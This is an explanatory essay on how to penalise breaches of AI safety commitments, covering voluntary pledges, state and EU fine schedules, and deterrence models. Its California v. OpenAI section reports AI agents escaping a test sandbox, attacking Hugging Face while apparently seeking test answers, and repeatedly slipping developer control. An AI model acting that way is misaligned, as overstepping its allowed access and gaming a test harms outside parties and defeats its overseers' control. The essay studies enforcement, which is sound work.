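# Graduated versus all-or-nothing consequences for breaking AI safety commitments

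## What AI developers have promised, and two ways to punish a broken promise

An AI safety commitment is a company's promise about how it will handle the dangers of the AI models it builds. Companies usually promise to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, protect it against theft and misuse, and withhold it if those protections are not ready. More than twenty companies have made such promises since 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Most did so voluntarily, and the best-known documents they signed include no penalty for breaking a promise.

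Anyone who wants developers to keep such promises has to decide how to punish a breach, meaning any failure to do what a commitment requires, from filing a report late to releasing a model with no safeguards at all. An all-or-nothing (or cliff-edge) penalty has no consequence below a set line and one fixed, severe consequence above it. For example, a sprinter who leaves the blocks too early is disqualified, however small the margin. A graduated penalty grows with the severity of the breach, the number of earlier breaches, or both, as speeding fines do in many countries.

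### Three kinds of commitment

The most detailed commitments are the ones companies write for themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. As of December 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. The thresholds were called High and Critical, and they covered areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI promised not to deploy a model at the High level until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it required safeguards even during development.

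METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. A promise to stop training or deployment when the required safeguards are not ready is a pause commitment. (Anthropic's was in METR's count; the company has since dropped it.)

Public pledges are shorter and cover more companies. In July 2023 seven developers made eight promises to the White House, eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming), to report publicly on what the models can do, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies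 intended to keep these promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

Sixteen companies went further at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised that, "in the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. This is a very strong promise, but there is no penalty for breaking it. The companies also kept the right to change their approach, as long as they explained the change in public.

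Developers have also made agreements with governments or with each other. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. They also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", a phrase that Basu (2026) quoted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* alongside the instruction that companies should police themselves.

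The accord had no deadlines at first. In early December the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

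An accord like this differs only slightly from a public pledge, but it can add a counterparty who expects something specific and will notice if it does not arrive. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* relayed a Politico report that, by late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. The institute could at least tell that the access was missing. It is harder for outsiders to spot a breach of the voluntary model-testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026, because the government had still not published the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared that September.

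### Who can make a breach hurt

A company is the first to judge whether it has followed its own safety framework. Its board can block a release or remove an executive. Regulators in California and the EU can now also impose fines in some cases. Customers can take their business elsewhere, but only if they learn of the breach. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that people outside a company often cannot tell whether it follows its framework. This applies to customers, rival developers and governments.

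Courts and consumer-protection agencies can use a public pledge to hold AI developers accountable. Soon after the first White House pledges, a law firm argued in *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* that the US Federal Trade Commission can enforce them, but conceded that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" leave companies some leeway. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes a slower route through negligence law. Courts deciding whether a company was careless often look at what similar companies do, so if enough developers keep a promise for long enough, it can become the standard of reasonable care, even for a developer that never signed a pledge. However, a negligence claim needs a victim, so this route is available only after someone has been harmed.

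Employees have had mixed results in pressing AI developers to make promises and keep them. In 2018, after staff protests over a military contract, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It later dismissed employees who protested against another government contract, and in 2025 it withdrew the promise.

The obvious enforcers of an agreement are the other parties to it. A government can legislate or take its contracts elsewhere, and the September accord mentions possible future laws. Rival signatories are a weaker check than they seem. Wildeford describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them do better if all are careful but each gains by moving faster than the rest. When one developer skips a precaution, the easiest response for its competitors is to skip it too, which leaves the offender no worse off than they are. Wildeford welcomes voluntary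 commitments as a first step towards stronger measures, but says one of their weaknesses is that a company can abandon them at any time with minimal immediate repercussions.

### How well developers have kept their pledges

The best evidence concerns the 2023 White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They then looked for proof that each of the 16 signatories had met each indicator, accepting only material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

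The mean score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3% (25 of 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps them market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information with the government. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible with eleven zeros and no full marks. The commitment on labelling AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92.2%, but this is inflated because many of the companies make no such models and passed by default.

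A company could score zero in this study on a commitment it had kept. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence, and a developer has a legitimate reason not to disclose how it protects its weights. The 53.3% therefore measures how much compliance an outsider could confirm. That may be more useful for designing penalties than a measure of actual compliance, because a breach must be established before it can be punished.

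High scores are also ambiguous, because companies may have earned them partly for things they would have done without any pledge. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' ordinary business already fitted the commitments better. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor what the companies did.

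There is less evidence about compliance with safety frameworks. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks "remain limited". Most frameworks were recent, little information was public, and no standardised external audits existed. The reviewers listed how fully companies meet their voluntary commitments as a gap in the evidence. The auditors due under the September accord might begin to fill that gap, depending on what they are allowed to see and whether they publish their findings.

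### The penalty as a function of severity

Let x be the severity of a breach, from 0 (full compliance) to 1 (complete disregard of the commitment). Let q be the detection probability, meaning the chance that someone with the power to punish establishes the breach, and let p(x) be the penalty if they do. A developer considering a breach of severity x then faces an expected penalty of q × p(x). For example, if the fine is $100 million and the detection probability is one in five, the expected penalty is $20 million.

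Most proposals fit one of four shapes of p(x). The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, and show the penalty under each schedule for a mild, a serious and a very serious breach.

| Shape | Rule | AI example | x = 0.2 | x = 0.6 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 0 below x = 0.5; 100 from there up | A regulator bans a model released without the required safeguards and ignores every lesser lapse | 0 | 100 | 100 |
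| Straight line | 100 × x | A developer pays a fixed sum for each day a safety report is late | 20 | 60 | 90 |
| Tiers | 10 for any breach below 0.3; 40 from 0.3 to 0.7; 100 above 0.7 | A late report brings a warning, a skipped test a fine, and missing safeguards a suspended release | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Rising with repetition | 100 × x, doubled for each earlier breach (here, one) | The fine doubles each time the same developer skips a required test | 40 | 120 | 180 |

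The single step is the all-or-nothing design, and the other three are graduated. Tiers are partly all-or-nothing, because the penalty jumps at each boundary and stays the same within a tier even if the breach is worse. A schedule that rises with repetition also depends on the number of earlier breaches, n, which someone has to track. Strictly, that schedule is p(x, n).

The shape of a penalty schedule is a separate choice from its maximum penalty. In the table, the tiers and the single step both reach 100, so a graduated schedule can also end in a ban. Some of the appeal of all-or-nothing penalties seems to come from their severity, but a graduated schedule can be just as severe at the top of its range. The two differ in how they treat less serious breaches. The extra penalty for making a breach slightly worse is its marginal deterrence, which on a graph is the slope of p(x). This slope is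 constant for a straight line, while for a single step it is zero everywhere except at the threshold.

All of this assumes that someone can measure x, which the existing texts make difficult. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. They rate only the documents, and a company's practice may be better or worse. More awkwardly, the researchers found that most developers use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development. If a company promises only to consider a pause, then considers it and carries on, it hasn't broken its promise, so x is 0 and the shape of the penalty doesn't matter.

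Vague commitments cause different problems under the two designs. An all-or-nothing penalty requires the parties to agree on only one point on the scale, but the whole penalty depends on that point, so the developer has strong reason to dispute it. A graduated schedule requires many more judgements, though less depends on each.

Under the voluntary pledges, the formal penalty is zero at every x, and any consequences of a breach come informally, through reputation, politics or the courts. Governments sometimes hint at more. In October 2026 the task force behind the accord told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A developer cannot tell from that phrase alone whether it would be punished less for reporting an incident late than for hiding it.

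### A pause is a duty, and its cost can work like a fine

People often use "consequence" to mean either what a developer must do when its model crosses a capability threshold or what happens to a developer that doesn't do it.

In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, described the typical safety promise as an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, delaying its work if necessary until it does. In his main example, a model can coach an amateur through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must then be able to stop users from getting that advice and keep terrorists from stealing the model's weights. If it can't, it should not deploy the model or even store it.

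A developer that finds the capability and pauses has kept its promise, so x is 0 and no penalty is due. It breaks the promise if it carries on. The duty can therefore be all-or-nothing while the punishment is graduated, or the reverse. A framework might require a full stop at a single threshold, with small fines for small failures to comply. Or it might require safeguards that tighten level by level, as OpenAI's does, with one drastic sanction for missing any of them. An argument for or against an all-or-nothing duty does not automatically apply to the punishment.

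The two are still connected, because the developer usually runs the tests and decides what they show. Suppose a pause would cost a company an amount C in lost sales and lost ground to rivals. If the company declares that its model has crossed the threshold, it is certain to lose C, which works like a fine for telling the truth. If it stays silent and continues, it pays a penalty p only if someone finds out, which has probability q, so its expected cost is q × p. On money alone, silence is cheaper whenever q × p is less than C. If a pause costs $500 million and the chance of detection is one in five, the penalty must exceed $2.5 billion to make disclosure cheaper.

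A company can stay silent without lying. Karnofsky notes that a model can appear to lack an ability in testing and then show it after different prompting, further training or access to more tools. Finding the full extent of a model's abilities takes skilled people and time, and a company that fears the result can test less thoroughly. The company owes nothing just below the threshold and C just above it, so it can save a great deal of money by interpreting an ambiguous result near the threshold as falling below it.

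Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests show the dangerous capability is near. This protects the public better, but crossing the earlier threshold still costs the developer just as much. Early planning, which he also argues for, does more to improve the incentive. A developer that expects the capability in two years can build the safeguards in the meantime, and if they are ready when it arrives, there is no pause and C is small. The cost falls mostly on developers that did not prepare, which is roughly where it should fall. But it also falls on a well-meaning company that faces a problem nobody has solved, as reliable protection against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) was when Karnofsky wrote.

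Fines also differ from pauses in that a regulator can reduce a fine for a company that admits breaking a commitment. Shortening a pause for the same reason would give up the protection the pause was meant to provide.

### Three tests for a penalty

The choice between graduated and all-or-nothing penalties turns on how each one performs in three situations.

A developer may break a commitment only in part, for example by running half of the required tests or releasing a model with weaker safeguards than it promised. A good penalty gives the developer a reason not to break the commitment and, if it has already started to, a reason not to go further.

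Self-reporting matters because developers know far more about their own models than outsiders do. Much of what a regulator learns will come from them, but they will volunteer it only if disclosure leaves them better off than waiting to get caught. The usual incentive is a self-reporting discount, a lower penalty for a developer that discloses its own breach before being caught.

The last test is incremental erosion, which is the weakening of a commitment through many small breaches, reinterpretations or amendments that go unanswered because none looked serious enough to challenge. A developer can delay one report, narrow one definition and change one "will" to "may", and after a few years the original promise is gone. A penalty passes this test if somebody has both the grounds and the motive to respond while the steps are still small.

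## The penalties the law now sets, and the shape of each

Four laws now back AI safety commitments with fines: the EU's AI Act and one state law each in California, New York and Illinois. All four set graduated fines, at least on paper. The three state fines are tiny compared with the revenue of the companies they apply to. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on older laws with quite different penalties.

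### California: up to $1 million, depending on severity

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). A developer is large if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

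A large developer can incur a fine in four ways:

- It fails to publish a required document or send it to the state.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.
- It fails to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days of discovering it.
- It fails to comply with its own framework.

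Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. The amount is "dependent upon the severity of the violation" and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The act has no scale of severity or list of factors to weigh, so a court would have to decide how severe a skipped test is compared with a late report.

In the notation used earlier, p(x) rises with x until it reaches a ceiling. Once a violation is bad enough to deserve the full $1 million, making it worse adds nothing to the fine. Marginal deterrence is therefore zero for the worst violations, which the public has most reason to fear.

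The developer also writes the rules it has to follow. It can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Existing frameworks are also often so vague that they contain little a developer could violate.

### New York and Illinois: more for repeat violations

New York's RAISE Act comes into force on 1 January 2027. Its penalty section, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), covers the same four kinds of violation as SB 53 and also makes the fine depend on severity. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This is a p(x, n) schedule, where x is the severity of the breach and n is the number of earlier ones.

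An amendment cut the New York fines to a tenth of their original $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes, which would presumably have removed the increase for repeat violations. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) also lists a charge of $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures. That penalty would grow linearly and be mild, since a company a year late would owe $365,000.

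Section 1427 does not define a "subsequent" violation. Suppose a developer fails to report three incidents in one month. If the second and third count as subsequent before the first has been punished, the maximum penalty is $7 million. If the higher rate applies only after the developer has lost a case, the maximum is $3 million. Under that second reading, a company could commit many violations at the lower rate while the first case was still in court.

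Illinois followed on 7 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its maximum penalties are the same as New York's, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to hire outside auditors, which no other US state does. The audits may matter more than the fines, because they should raise the detection probability, q, and the expected penalty rises in proportion to q.

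In all three states, the fine depends on one elected official deciding to sue. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly bar lawsuits by private parties. California doesn't expressly bar them, and it lets employees sue over retaliation for reporting a danger. The penalty sections in California and New York provide only for monetary penalties and include no power to stop a model.

### The EU: a percentage of turnover, beneath a power to withdraw

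The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Article 101 of the Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of these models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, did not change these limits.

*Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, allows the Commission to fine a provider that has acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules, giving the Commission misleading information, refusing it access to a model, and failing to carry out a measure it has requested under Article 93. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets the amount, so the fine is graduated. It must also take into account any commitments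 the provider has made under an EU code of practice.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The EU therefore combines a graduated fine with a more severe all-or-nothing measure, a combination missing from the American penalty sections. A provider that ignores a request to withdraw its model faces another Article 101 fine.

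| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum | What moves the amount | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Severity | Rises with severity up to a low ceiling |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Severity and earlier violations | Rises with severity and repetition |
| Illinois, Safety Measures Act | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Earlier violations | Rises with repetition |
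| EU, Article 101 | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nature, gravity and duration | Rises with severity, beneath a power to withdraw the model |

### California v. OpenAI

As of early December 2026, no fine under SB 53 or Article 101 seems to have become public, and New York and Illinois cannot impose fines before January 2027. The most important enforcement action so far came through a different mechanism.

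In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

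California's suit against OpenAI rests on two old areas of law. The state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public-nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of money OpenAI improperly obtained, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and court orders to end the practices and remove the nuisance.

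The total from the $2,500 penalty rises in proportion to the number of violations, regardless of how severe each one is. Surrender of profits depends on what the company gained, which may have little to do with how dangerous its conduct was. The models in the attack were experimental, so the state could struggle to show that OpenAI earned anything from them. Court orders are probably the most serious threat, since a judge could forbid the kind of testing that led to the attack. SB 53's penalty section gives the attorney general no comparable remedy.

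Florida sued before California did. Its June lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT seeks up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages and other remedies, according to PPC Land (2026). Four private groups are also using the Unfair Competition Law, asking a San Francisco court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They could not have sued for SB 53's fines because only the attorney general can recover them.

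### Why the state didn't rely on SB 53

The caption of Bonta's complaint cites the unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes but not SB 53, which was written specifically for the AI industry. Much of the reason is how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident.

Three of the four kinds of incident are death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

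The remaining kind requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the attack met all of these conditions. It is unclear whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI or just using every means available to finish the task. It is even harder to show an increase in catastrophic risk when the actual damage was small.

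Arnold and Llerena think SB 53's exemption for tests arguably doesn't apply to OpenAI's evaluation, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability and not to elicit deception of OpenAI itself. Their reading is closer to the law's text than that of KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which reported that SB 53 expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

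At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which runs the incident reporting system, said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Bonta would have had to contradict that office to sue OpenAI for failing to report the attack.

SB 53 therefore attaches a graduated fine to an all-or-nothing duty to report. If an incident falls just short of the statutory definition, the developer has no duty to report it and cannot be fined for staying silent. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers chose to narrow several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, in the same round of changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

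This explains only why the state couldn't easily use the reporting duty. SB 53 also punishes misleading statements and failure to comply with a published framework, and Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and ignoring its own policies. He might have built an SB 53 case on those accusations, but he would have had to show a breach of the published framework, and an internal policy may contain promises that the framework does not. He would also have gained little, because SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation and no court orders against the developer. The act leaves all other legal remedies open, so he could choose stronger ones.

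### The fines against revenue

SB 53's fines apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum for one violation is always less than 0.2% of revenue, and far less for the biggest developers. The revenue figures below are illustrative round numbers, starting at that $500 million threshold, without adjusting for exchange rates.

| Maximum for one violation | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $20 billion | Revenue of $200 billion |
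|---|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois ($1 million) | 0.2% | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| A repeat violation in New York or Illinois ($3 million) | 0.6% | 0.015% | 0.0015% |
| EU (3% of turnover) | 3% ($15 million) | 3% ($600 million) | 3% ($6 billion) |

A company with $20 billion in revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum would cost it about 11 days of revenue. The European fine keeps its bite as a company grows, while the American ones fade away. (The EU's fixed alternative of €15 million matters only for providers with turnover below €500 million, since 3% of anything larger is already more.)

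These penalties look even weaker next to the cost of keeping a promise. In the earlier example, a pause would cost a company $500 million. Even if the state were certain to catch a company that skipped the pause, a single maximum fine under SB 53 would take back only one five-hundredth of what the company saved, so a company weighing only money would not pause to avoid it.

### How the count can outweigh the cap

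All of this assumes a single violation, but SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If a developer's framework promises to monitor every internal test, and the developer leaves monitoring off for 60 days and runs 200 tests in that time, the state could count one violation, 60 or 200. The maximum fine for the same conduct would be $1 million, $60 million or $200 million.

The same problem is more extreme in the OpenAI case. About 700 agents joined the attack, and Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI has also told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. The table shows the penalties under the Unfair Competition Law for each way of counting, and the maximum under SB 53 if SB 53 applied.

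| What counts as one violation | Number | At $2,500 each, per defendant | At SB 53's maximum of $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole attack | 1 | $2,500 | $1 million |
| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 | $80 million |
| Each agent in the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $700 million |
| Each automated action | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $17 billion |

Courts are unlikely to accept the higher counts, because the law concerns a company's business practices, and a single command from a runaway agent is an odd example of one. The state might do better by counting each person OpenAI misled about its safeguards as a violation. At $2,500 per violation, a million people would mean $2.5 billion per defendant, even though SB 53's penalty per violation is 400 times larger.

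Counting violations sensibly could fix SB 53's main weakness. A breach that lasted longer or affected more models would produce more violations, so the total penalty would keep rising even after the fine for each violation reached its cap. But a developer deciding whether to turn its monitoring back on needs to know how much another day would add to the penalty, and it can't know that if a judge settles the count years later. Legislators could easily solve this by stating that each day, each model or each unreported incident is a separate violation.

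### Are the fines too small?

At the signing of the Illinois act, the state's attorney general, Kwame Raoul, conceded that a $3 million fine could be called too little but described it as "a beginning step", according to Fisher Phillips. An article in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes under the RAISE Act "modest". There are also doubts about whether the fines are having any effect. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

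Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks it is strong, though he doesn't consider the work finished. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

Some argue for a light law because little is known about which rules work. Singer and colleagues warn in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that acting too early "risks entrenching ineffective policies", though they accept that delay is also dangerous. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence, with companies designing and disclosing their own safety practices and the government checking their claims. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls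 mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

These are good arguments for light duties but much weaker ones for light fines. If the law's purpose is to gather evidence, hiding or falsifying that evidence undermines it more than anything else a company can do, and a heavy fine for that would not lock in any untested technical rule. The case for light fines is stronger when a company breaches its own framework. A large fine for that would punish developers that make specific promises and spare those that make vague ones, so companies might promise less. A legislature could reasonably set a high maximum fine for deception and a lower one for missing a self-imposed target, whereas SB 53 sets the same maximum for both.

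In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was the first major developer to call for changes to the law. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

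The proposal would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, since a developer would have to watch for similar break-ins even if nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena would go further and have developers report any event likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, including unexpected abilities and security failures. They argue that such a wide duty is reasonable as long as each report takes little effort. Either change would make SB 53's fines apply to more events. But if the maximum stayed at $1 million, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could still pay the fine for an unreported break-in with less than half an hour's revenue.

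## How each design deters partial breaches

A developer that has promised four weeks of safety testing can break the promise by stopping after three weeks, stopping after one, or skipping the tests entirely. Which of these it chooses depends partly on whether the penalty grows with the size of the breach or is the same for any breach.

Economists usually analyse such choices with a method that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime. Becker assumed that offenders compare the gain from an offence with the punishment they risk, and commit it if the gain is larger. This is a crude picture of an AI company, where many people care about safety for its own sake, but it isolates the effect of the penalty.

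### Where a developer stops

Let b(x) be the developer's gain from a breach of severity x, for example from launching a model earlier. The expected penalty is q × p(x), as before, so the developer picks the x that maximises

b(x) − q·p(x).

Suppose it is considering a slightly worse breach. Its gain rises by the slope of b, written b′(x), and its expected penalty rises by q times the slope of p. The developer keeps going as long as the extra gain is larger, and stops where the two are equal:

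b′(x) = q·p′(x).

An all-or-nothing penalty has no slope on either side of its line, so a developer below the line cuts corners until it gets there, and one that has crossed carries on until it has nothing left to gain. That leaves two sensible choices, which are to stop just short of the line or to disregard the commitment completely. If the line is at s and the penalty is P, the developer stops short when

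q·P > b(1) − b(s).

In words, the expected penalty has to exceed the extra gain from going all the way.

If every offence carries the heaviest penalty available, an offender has no reason to choose a lesser offence. George Stigler illustrated this in 1970 with a thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take $5,000. He was answering an implication of Becker's theory, that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them harder, because fines are cheap to raise and inspectors are expensive. An $80 million fine with a one-in-two chance of detection and a $400 million fine with a one-in-ten chance both have an expected value of $40 million. A government that followed this reasoning fully would set the maximum penalty for every offence.

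Steven Shavell's 1992 note on marginal deterrence models an offender who chooses between a more harmful act and a less harmful one. Marginal deterrence is now a standard part of the theory of law enforcement, and Polinsky and Shavell (2008) survey it in *law, public enforcement of*. But if a government already punishes the worst breach with the heaviest penalty it can impose, it can make the penalty schedule steeper only by punishing small breaches more lightly, and some developers that would have complied will then commit small breaches.

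Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, worked out the best penalty schedule when people can choose among many levels of a harmful activity and the authorities monitor all levels at the same rate. They found that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm does, and some very minor acts should be legal. For more harmful acts, how fast the penalty should rise depends on the costs of monitoring relative to those of prosecution and punishment. So even a graduated schedule designed for marginal deterrence can, like an all-or-nothing one, leave the smallest breaches unpunished. A safety report that arrives an hour late, for example, should probably carry no penalty.

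### A worked example

Suppose Developer A gains b(x) = 100x − 50x² million dollars. The first corners it cuts are the most valuable, perhaps because they bring the launch forward by weeks, and the last are worth almost nothing. If it ignores the commitment completely, it gains $50 million. The detection probability is 0.5.

Under an all-or-nothing penalty of $80 million for any breach with x of 0.2 or more, A gains $18 million just below the threshold and risks no penalty. If A crosses the threshold, its best choice is x = 1, where it gains $50 million but faces an expected penalty of $40 million, for a net gain of $10 million. A therefore stays just under 0.2.

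Now replace the step with a straight line that rises from zero to the same $80 million at x = 1. The expected penalty is 40x, so its slope is 40. The slope of A's gain is 100 − 100x, and the two are equal at x = 0.6. A goes three times as far as it did under the step. (It keeps $18 million after the expected penalty in both cases, so A itself has no reason to prefer either design.)

Developer B's gains are 50% larger, b(x) = 150x − 75x², perhaps because it has more customers waiting. Under the step penalty, it can keep $27 million by stopping just short of x = 0.2 or $35 million by going to x = 1 and risking the penalty, so it goes to x = 1. Under the straight-line penalty, it stops at about x = 0.73, where its marginal gain, 150 − 150x, equals 40.

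Charging $80 million for any breach at all would fail even against A. A earns nothing from full compliance but still comes out $10 million ahead after the penalty if it disregards the commitment completely, so it chooses x = 1. The earlier step worked on A only because it let A keep $18 million from minor breaches, and the stricter rule removes that incentive to stop.

The table adds two schedules with twice the maximum penalty.

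| Penalty schedule | How far A goes | How far B goes |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million from x = 0.2 | Just under 0.2 | 1 |
| Straight line rising to $80 million | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| $80 million for any breach | 1 | 1 |
| $160 million for any breach | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line rising to $160 million | 0.2 | 0.47 |

Neither design is always better. With a maximum penalty of $160 million, zero tolerance gets full compliance from both developers, while the straight line gets it from neither. With a maximum of $80 million, zero tolerance gets no compliance from either developer. An all-or-nothing penalty works very well when it is large compared with what developers stand to gain, and very badly otherwise. A straight line is a poor way to get full compliance here because the first small breach is the most tempting, and the line has to be steep enough to outweigh it. The line would have to rise to $200 million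 to keep developer A from breaching at all, whereas a zero-tolerance penalty would need to be only a little over $100 million.

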